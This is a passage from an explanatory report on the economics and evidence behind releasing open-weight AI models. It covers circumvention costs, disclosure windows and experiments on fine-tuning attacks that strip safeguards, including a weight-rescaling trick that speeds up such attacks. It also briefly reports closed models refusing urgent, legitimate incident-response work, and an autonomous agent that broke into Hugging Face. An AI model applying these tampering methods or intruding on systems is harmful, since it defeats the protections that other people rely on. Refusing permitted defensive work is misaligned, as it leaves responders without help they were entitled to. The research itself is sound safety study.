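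The tested safeguards fall far short of both figures. The pretraining data filtering that AISI studied with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, among the strongest so far, withstood an estimated $200 of fine-tuning on a model with about seven billion parameters. The lower target is about 140 times that amount, and the higher one is 3,700 times. The $200 estimate may itself be too high, because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the apparent resistance to the particular way the weights represent the model.

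The hardware rate is roughly right as a long-run average. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which would raise the lower target to $33,000. But performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips took over.

Most small attackers would rent processors rather than buy them, and rental prices have risen recently. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the cost of a 100-hour job on one processor from $170 to $235. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, H100 rental prices later stood 35% above their January level, prices for the newer B200 had more than doubled, and even six-year-old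 A100s cost more than at the start of the year. A shortage like this makes tampering more expensive for a while, but a developer can't count on one lasting three years.

The software rate is much less certain. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on little data and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change them almost tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a higher figure by looking at the least computing any model has needed to match an earlier level of capability.

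Training costs fell more slowly in one well-documented case. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. Hardware and software improvements together had cut the cost about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and some improvements save more on larger models.

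| Assumption | Yearly decline factor | Removal cost needed today |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone | 1.4 | $27,000 |
| Same rate as retraining GPT-2 | 2.5 | $156,000 |
| Hardware, and software at 3 times a year | 4.2 | $740,000 |
| Hardware, and software at 10 times a year | 14 | $27 million |

In the last row, the target exceeds the $10 million it cost to train Evo 2. At that rate, no safeguard on such a model could meet the target, because within three years an attacker with $10,000 could train a replacement.

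Using one rate for everything is also a problem, because the faster rates apply more naturally to retraining than to tampering. The software estimates measure how much less computing a developer needs to train a *new* model to a given level, whereas an attacker altering an old model is stuck with its design. Better data and fine-tuning methods would help the attacker, but a more efficient kind of network would not.

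If tampering gets cheaper only as fast as hardware does, while retraining gets cheaper by a factor of 4.2 each year, the developer has two requirements to meet instead of one. For both costs to stay above $10,000 after three years, tampering has to cost at least $27,000 today and retraining at least $740,000. Many large models would easily meet the retraining requirement, so the developer could concentrate on tampering, which is much easier than building a safeguard that costs $740,000 to break. But attack methods don't improve smoothly, and sudden advances can't be predicted from a yearly average.

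The $200 estimate is for a small model, and a larger one costs more to fine-tune. A simple way to describe the difference is a power law:

C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ

C₀ is the cost of removing the safeguards from a model with N₀ parameters, and C is the cost for a model with N parameters. The exponent k describes how fast the cost grows with size. If a model is ten times as large, removal costs ten times as much when k is 1 and 100 times as much when k is 2.

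For ordinary models, the computing needed to train on each word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. So the exponent k is about 1 if large and small models need the same amount of hostile training text. The $200 cost would then rise to $2,000 at 70 billion parameters and $20,000 at 700 billion. An exponent above 1 means the larger model also needs more text. The table gives the exponent a safeguard would need to withstand a $10,000 attack for three years.

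| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, 1.4× decline | 70 billion, 4.2× decline | 700 billion, 1.4× decline | 700 billion, 4.2× decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With the slower decline, a safeguard like the existing one would nearly suffice for a model of 700 billion parameters if the exponent k were 1. For a model of 70 billion, k would have to be above 2, which is a lot to hope for. In the least favourable case, a model ten times as large would have to cost about 3,700 times as much to alter.

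Nobody knows what k is for models of this size. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and may infer missing material from related subjects, which would push k below 1. Many of the largest also use only some of their weights for each word, so fine-tuning them takes less computing than their total size suggests. However, *DETER* (2026) reports that the computing needed to undo one kind of suppression during pretraining rose more than fivefold from its smallest model to its largest, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that the advantage of filtering over a method applied after training also grew with size. None of the models in those comparisons had more than about two billion parameters, so extending the trend to 700 billion is very uncertain.

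The three-year period and the $10,000 budget are also assumptions. The release of a rival model may end the protection long before cheaper computing does. The budget is a plausible limit for a lone amateur but a minor expense for an established criminal group.

### What the capability is worth

The developer can at least try to estimate in money what misuse is worth to criminals. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against confusing what a security flaw costs to find with what a buyer will pay for it. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into iPhones through flaws unknown to Apple, but it was paying for attacks that were exclusive and reliable. A model that anyone can download isn't exclusive, so its value to a criminal depends on what the criminal can do with it that others can't do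 more cheaply.

Attackers also have easier methods. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 industry report in which attackers got in through stolen or misused login details in 22% of breaches and through software flaws in 20%. A model that finds flaws cheaply won't add much to the income of a gang that already gets in with stolen passwords.

It may add more for criminals who attack many small targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, including unusual systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual work. The economics are those of any business with a fixed cost and many customers:

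Profit = n(v − c) − C

Here n is the number of targets, v the average takings per target, c the cost of attacking each one, and C the circumvention cost. Suppose an average target yields $20, counting failures. A criminal who spends $50 of labour on each target loses money however cheap the model is. If an agent brings that cost down to $1, the profit is $19 per target, and the criminal recovers the cost of removing a $10,000 safeguard after 527 targets. Recovering a removal cost of $740,000 takes about 39,000 targets, which might deter a small operator but not a large one.

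The cost per target will likely keep falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance had dropped five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Each drop makes more targets profitable, so misuse can become more valuable while the circumvention cost falls.

There is no comparable sum for someone who wants to kill large numbers of people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that open-weight models with dangerous biological capabilities would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. It puts COVID-19's death toll at around 30 million, so the added risk comes to at least 30,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. It also measures the harm to society,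 which doesn't help the developer estimate how much an attacker would pay. The developer therefore has to go back to the affordability test for this attacker and ask who could carry out the whole plan.

Removing the safeguard may be a small part of the cost of such a plan. If the laboratory work costs $200,000, raising the removal cost from $200 to $10,000 increases the total by less than 5%, and an attacker who can pay for the laboratory can almost certainly pay that too. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* therefore favours controls on DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and dangerous materials, which would work about equally well whether the attacker's model was open or closed.

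A safeguard that is cheap to remove could still discourage some people early on. Someone with a vague intention might spend an afternoon questioning a downloaded model, find it helpful, and only then start looking for money and a laboratory. If removing the safeguard cost $10,000, some of these people would stop before committing themselves to anything, unless a hobbyist had already posted a version without it.

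## Models of the publisher's decision

An attacker compares a capability's value with what it takes to get it. A developer deciding whether to publish has more to consider, including the harm that would happen even if the weights stayed private, the good an open model does, and the protections that could be put in place during a delay. The developer also has to allow for mistakes, since waiting too long loses some months of benefit, while publishing too early can't be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends that developers act on weaker signs of danger when they plan to publish the weights than when they plan to keep them private.

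### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and sources already make possible. A model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little if the same facts are in an online encyclopedia. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, works out how much of this harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and writes down the remaining uncertainties.

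Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too. They considered the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable, because once someone had tuned an open image model to a particular person, people with no expertise could make the images on a laptop or phone, and there was no good defence.

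Later events have weakened the first of these verdicts. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had used an open model to automate the search for flaws, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3 because it was skilled at finding flaws.

The result also depends on the baseline. A developer who compares a new model with the best existing open one will usually find a small difference, but these differences can add up. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose existing models cause $100 million of harm a year, and developers publish any model that adds less than 10% to the current total. Fifteen releases that each add 5% would all pass, and the yearly harm would reach $208 million. The report's remedy is to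 set a tolerable total first. With a ceiling of $150 million, the ninth release would fail, though better defences could allow more releases under the same ceiling.

Competition causes a related problem, because two developers about to publish equally capable models can each point to the other and find a marginal risk of zero, although the two releases together cause all of the harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discussed a similar excuse that AI researchers often gave, that another group would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would also disregard the argument that earlier publications already contain most of the material. Disregarding earlier releases is harder to accept for model weights, because withholding a model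 protects nobody from an equally dangerous one that is already public. When estimating marginal risk, a developer could reasonably take into account models that are already public and ignore those that others might release.

Marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say their method has no way to weigh risks against benefits and doesn't count what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

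### What openness is worth

Publishing weights saves others the cost of training a model. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million in early 2024. A hospital can also run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and a small language community can tune one for its own language when commercial developers have no reason to do so.

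Researchers need weights for many studies of how models work internally. They also need models that stay available, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. Kapoor and colleagues add the political benefit that publishing weights lets people other than the developer decide what a model may output. Having a variety of models also offers some protection, because a flaw in one model does more damage when everybody depends on it.

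Kapoor and colleagues note limits to most of these benefits. Without the training data, researchers can't use the weights to trace where a model's biases came from. Developers of open models get less user feedback for improving the next version. More competition among models also does little to reduce concentration in the chip market.

A developer who subtracts the risk that existing open models already pose should also subtract the benefits they already provide. If an equally good open model exists, publishing a second one adds little harm, but it also does little more for users such as hospitals.

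### When removable safeguards still help

Commey puts the benefits and harms into one sum. The developer has four options:

- keep the model behind a controlled service
- give selected defenders early access, then publish
- publish at once with safeguards
- publish at once with minimal restrictions

For each option, Commey adds up the yearly benefits, subtracts the yearly harm and gives later years less weight. Commey then subtracts a fixed amount once for lasting losses, such as those caused by being unable to recall copies of the weights.

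The decision affects the sophisticated and opportunistic attackers described in the previous section, and scattered defenders such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders both look for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the attackers take about a year on average to find one and the defenders about 17 months. After one year, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate publication therefore helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. If it were twice as useful for attack, the attackers would gain more. Opportunists who have no other route to a substitute gain nearly all of the model's capability from publication.

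Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, and gives them the same capability whether the developer includes safeguards or not. The safeguards can still be worth including if they deter enough opportunists to make up for the legitimate work they obstruct:

Advantage of safeguards = (δm − βfd + b₁ − b₀)/ρ + I₀ − I₁

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without safeguards, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. The defenders' capability is d, β converts it into harm prevented, and f is the share of it they lose to refusals and other friction. The other yearly benefits are b₁ with safeguards and b₀ without, and I₁ and I₀ are the matching one-time losses. Dividing by the discount rate ρ turns a yearly amount into a total. Safeguards are the better choice when the result is above zero.

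Suppose opportunists would do $100 million of harm a year with an unrestricted model, and defenders would use it to prevent $200 million. Safeguards deter 60% of the misuse, which saves $60 million. They also obstruct 10% of the defensive work, a loss of $20 million, and cost other users $15 million. If the one-time losses are equal, safeguards are worth $25 million a year, or about $71 million in total at Commey's discount rate of 35%. They would break even if they deterred 35% of the misuse.

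Deterrence may not last, however, because once someone posts a copy with the safeguards broken, opportunists can download it. Much then depends on whether legitimate users download it too.

| Situation | Misuse prevented | Defence lost | Other benefits lost | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people use an altered copy | $60 million | $20 million | $15 million | +$25 million |
| Most opportunists use one, legitimate users don't | $10 million | $20 million | $15 million | −$25 million |
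| Most of both groups use one | $10 million | $4 million | $3 million | +$3 million |

The case in the middle row could happen, since a bank may refuse to run a model that a stranger has altered. In that case, the safeguards mostly burden people they were not meant to stop. A higher circumvention cost helps here by delaying the first altered copy. It could also slow sophisticated attackers, which Commey's assumption leaves out.

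With Commey's illustrative values, safeguards need to deter about a third of opportunistic misuse if one unit of defensive capability prevents one unit of harm. Commey assumes they deter 62%, but neither number comes from data.

The same caution applies to the comparison of all four options. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. But the share for controlled access fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32% when Commey widened them. A developer therefore can't use these percentages to judge which option is probably right. The formula is more useful as a list of things to measure, starting with how many opportunists a safeguard deters and how much legitimate work it blocks.

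### A head start for defenders

The idea of giving defenders early access comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw commonly gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before telling the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI models by treating a release as a game with three players. The developer moves first by announcing how many weeks it will keep a new model from attackers. An attacker and a defender then race over the same software flaws.

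The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and the strength of its AI model determines the chance of success. After the patch ships, the attacker can also study it to locate the flaw. Landolt and colleagues solved the game by working backwards from the last week to find each side's best moves, then compared the developer's options.

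With no direct measurements available, a panel of five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimates were a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. At those rates, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly twelve weeks, so on average the patch ships first.

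Giving both attackers and defenders a better model doesn't make attacks less frequent. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides steadily stronger models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders ended up barely better off. Giving only defenders access to Mythos Preview for 24 weeks, the best window, brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

The figure of 168 days depends heavily on the penalty the model assigns to the developer for each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues set this at 0.05, on a scale where a fully exposed flaw does 1 unit of damage a week. They had no data for it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. At that value, 24 weeks of delay carry a penalty of 1.2 units and benefit the defenders by 3.48. If the penalty were more than 0.145 a week, the same window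 would be worse than immediate publication, though a shorter one might still be better. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks instead of 24.

The evidence for having some window is stronger than the evidence for any particular length. Landolt and colleagues reran the game with capability estimates drawn from the range of the panel's disagreement, and 80% to 95% of the runs favoured early access for defenders. But every run kept the attacker a full generation behind until the window closed. That assumption is doubtful for a window of five and a half months. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, so a rival's open model could arrive before the window closes.

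Commey's model includes that possibility. If defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ per year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, the chance that the defenders finish first within a window of τ years is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a 168-day window succeeds 58% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help. Defenders who need more time may therefore gain more from help with testing and installing patches than from a later publication date.

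Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, according to Landolt and colleagues. Anthropic kept the weights, so partners could not pass them on. An open-weight developer can get the same protection by hosting the model for chosen partners before publishing it. A public preview differs because attackers can sign up too, as they could when Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights.

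### When publication helps attackers more

The 90-day custom works because of several features of software. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users less. Disclosure therefore often helps defenders more than attackers, at least after the maker has had time to prepare.

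In other fields, defences can be harder to develop or deploy. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no cheap fix, because owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. Research on making a virus may help an attacker even if nobody can produce a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether a defence exists, what it costs and how quickly it can spread. They also ask whether attackers and defenders could have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it.

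Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits the way people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The fraud relied on people's trust in familiar voices, which no company can patch. A program that detects synthetic speech might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would reduce privacy and cause some false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, though its other benefits might still justify it.

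Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a release helps attackers of middling ability most, because very weak attackers can't use what the developer publishes and very strong ones don't need it. They call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". For weights, it includes people who can run and adapt a model but can't afford to train one.

Their paper covered research in general and was written before open models could do much hacking. Software has since lost some of its advantage. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that turning a patch into a working exploit now takes hours instead of days or weeks, while users still take weeks to install patches.

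### The public argument in 2026

Most of these questions came up in a dispute over open weights in July 2026, which began with a break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says that an autonomous AI agent got into part of its systems and left a record of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried to analyse the record with leading closed models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the record to another company.

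*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, presents the case as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. The case is a good example of the friction in Commey's formula, because safeguards blocked urgent, legitimate work. Hugging Face was more careful and said that this was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Commey suggests that providers could give verified emergency responders special access, or that important organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. The attacking agent came from OpenAI, which had been testing it internally with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of what attackers do with published weights.

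A week later, on July 24, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on US policymakers to support open-weight models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that more outside testers would find more flaws. The last argument follows the history of open-source software, where a fix can reach most users, but an attacker using an open-weight model has no reason to install better safeguards.

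Google and OpenAI signed after the first announcement, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders and gave biology as the most likely exception, because attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

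Shevlane and Dafoe drew much the same distinction, and the letter doesn't address it, because its examples of defence come from cybersecurity. But Amodei leaves the hardest decision open too, because he doesn't say what should happen to a capable open model that fails the tests.

Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey points out that a company earning money from controlled access may restrict a model more than is good for society, while one that publishes to undercut a competitor may restrict it too little. A developer's preference is therefore weak evidence about which policy is best for everyone else.

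Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought in 2025 that publication might be worth it even though the direct harm could be very large. He estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the annual loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits were that large. But he also thought that far more capable systems might later escape human control, and he put the expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at around 20% of humanity. Open models could reduce that danger by letting more outside researchers study them and making the public more aware of what AI can do.

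The second number is so large that a tiny change in it can outweigh the first. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of publication would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the expected toll by more than one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by that amount, for example by speeding up the development of more dangerous systems, the expected deaths from publication would double. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether publication raises or lowers the toll. Greenblatt called the benefit uncertain and did not campaign for such releases. He also wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data, which would reduce the deaths without giving up much of the research. One objection is that outside safety researchers mostly use smaller models, so they would lose little if developers kept the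 largest ones closed. Greenblatt agreed that the case for publication would weaken if companies gave researchers better access to closed models.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, recommends waiting. It argues that AI will make biological attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so a small attack would probably come first and push governments to act. The essay acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the small attack might never come. It doesn't address another drawback of waiting, which is that a ban after the first attack could stop new releases but would leave already downloaded models in circulation.

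## Experiments on how much effort undoes a safeguard

Researchers have tried for several years to build safeguards that make tampering take more effort. Peter Henderson and colleagues stated this aim in the title of a 2023 paper, *Self-Destructing Models: Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models*. In most of the experiments below, researchers build a safeguard into a model, then act as the attacker by fine-tuning it and measure how much training brings back the suppressed behaviour or knowledge. They measure training in steps or tokens. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples, and a token is a word or a fragment of one.

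Measuring a safeguard's resistance requires carrying out the attack, because a model's score at release is a poor guide to it. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four suppression methods to a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors. They then trained each version on further facts about the same authors. All four versions had scored low at release on a measure of how readily a model reproduces such facts, but all four could still learn. One version's score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 and another's from 0.112 to 0.326.

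### Small changes that reversed results

In 2024 two research groups reported defences that seemed to survive heavy fine-tuning. One, RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful questions. In its developers' tests, the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other, TAR, suppresses knowledge related to weapons. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

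Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests with the developers' own models and code. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the training examples so that each of five runs went slightly differently. At two of the settings they tried, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result, so the developers had reported their test correctly, but it happened to be a run in which the defence held. TAR also failed in some runs when little but the random order changed. In other tests, the results shifted when Qi and colleagues used different software for the same training, adjusted its settings slightly, or changed the format of the questions.

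An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each run costs $50 and works one time in five, the attacker can expect to spend $250, but a defender who tests the attack only once will probably see it fail. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as a safe's rating does.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similar sensitivity in nine defences that developers add after training. They applied each defence to the same eight-billion-parameter model and varied how far each attack step moved the weights. An attack succeeded when the model scored above 60% on a multiple-choice biology test. With the smallest movements, seven of the nine defences held out for the full 510 steps. With the largest, all nine failed after an average of 20 to 66 steps, compared with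 10 for an unprotected model. A developer who tested only the smallest movements would have greatly overestimated most of these defences.

### Leaving the material out

All nine defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, instead tested filtering the pretraining data so that the model would never learn it.

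The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design and 550 billion tokens of text for each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a small language model to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged in the final phase, so it removed only 5% there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

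O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a proxy benchmark, WMDP-Bio. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology and laboratory techniques that are related to weapons but that its makers considered harmless. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. That left 868 questions. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

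On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. This attack, the basis of the $200 estimate, took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas attackers had undone earlier defences within several hundred steps.

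The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, one of the best existing defences, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. This defence quickly stopped working, although the Wikipedia text contained no such material. The filtered models' scores did not change. An attacker could therefore break circuit breaking without finding any documents on biology, and a company adapting the model to its own business could break it by accident.

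Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract along with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little, though it could add more for a novice who can find a paper but can't understand it.

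The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the relevant documents with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

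O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get suitable documents than to pay for the computing. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the standard benchmark, so its models were weak for their size. A stronger model may work out more of what the filter removed.

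### The same model written differently

In October 2026 *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged these results. Its lead author, Domenic Rosati, also led the tests of the nine defences. The paper argues that two sets of weights can give exactly the same answers and contain the same information, yet learn at very different speeds.

A model with only two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and an attacker wants the product ab to equal 1. Two versions both have a = 0, but b is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both turn every input into zero, so their answers are identical, and neither contains any trace of what the attacker wants. Standard training changes a by the step size times b times the remaining error, and that error is 1 in both versions. With a step size of 0.1, the first version moves to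 a = 0.1 and its product becomes 0.1. The second moves to a = 0.2 and its product becomes 0.4, which is four times the progress in one step. If a and b were both zero, neither weight would ever move, because the change in each is proportional to the other.

Large models contain many groups of weights that work like a and b. Anyone who has the weights can make one group larger and the other smaller by the same factor, which leaves every answer the same but changes how fast the model learns. The paper concludes that removing information can't by itself guarantee that an attack will take any particular number of steps. In one example, the released model contains no information about the forbidden task but learns it in a single step.

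The researchers then tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the stricter filter. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly. They fine-tuned each version on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, three times, and tested it on 100 held-out questions.

| Model | Score on training questions | Score on held-back questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
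|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rewriting, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology text. This is the paper's evidence that the resistance is an artefact. In a separate experiment on a tiny model with a different kind of suppression, rewriting cut the steps needed to undo the suppression from 280 to 25, though the researchers tried this only once.

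The rewriting takes only one pass over some of the weights and needs no data or training, so it adds almost nothing to an attacker's effort. A developer can't assume that attackers will leave the weights unchanged.

But the test is much narrower than the one it was used to criticise. It used 293 training steps on the benchmark's own questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 on scientific text. It also included questions that they had dropped as guessable, so some of the improvement may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. After the attack, the filtered model scored 45.3%, which is about what someone would get by always choosing the longest answer.

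A gap of six points also remained between the unfiltered model and the faster filtered one on the held-back questions. With only 100 questions, chance could easily account for a gap of that size, but the true gap could also be larger. More importantly, the researchers never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker would want the fastest version of either model, and the experiment can't show how far the filtered one would trail if both had been rewritten for speed. The mathematics is exact only for the simplest training method, and the researchers acknowledge that other methods need their own analysis.

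The paper formally concludes that removing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery, and it accepts that filtering may still slow some attacks. This is a more modest claim than its description of the *Deep Ignorance* results. The experiment doesn't contradict the finding that Wikipedia text broke circuit breaking but not filtering. It also doesn't test how long the rewritten filtered model would withstand training on scientific text, which is closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

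Rosati and colleagues had already included the filtered model in their February tests. It passed 60% after about 126 steps with the largest movements they tried on it, but reached only 48% in 510 steps with smaller ones. At the largest setting it lasted longer than any of the nine other defences, but it was also a weaker model to begin with, so filtering may not fully explain the result.

### Resistance and model size

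A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, so developers of larger models need to know how a safeguard's resistance changes with model size. *DETER*, published in November 2026, reports one of the few experiments to measure this. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL trained models of four sizes, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting medical text. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much text this took, in millions of tokens.

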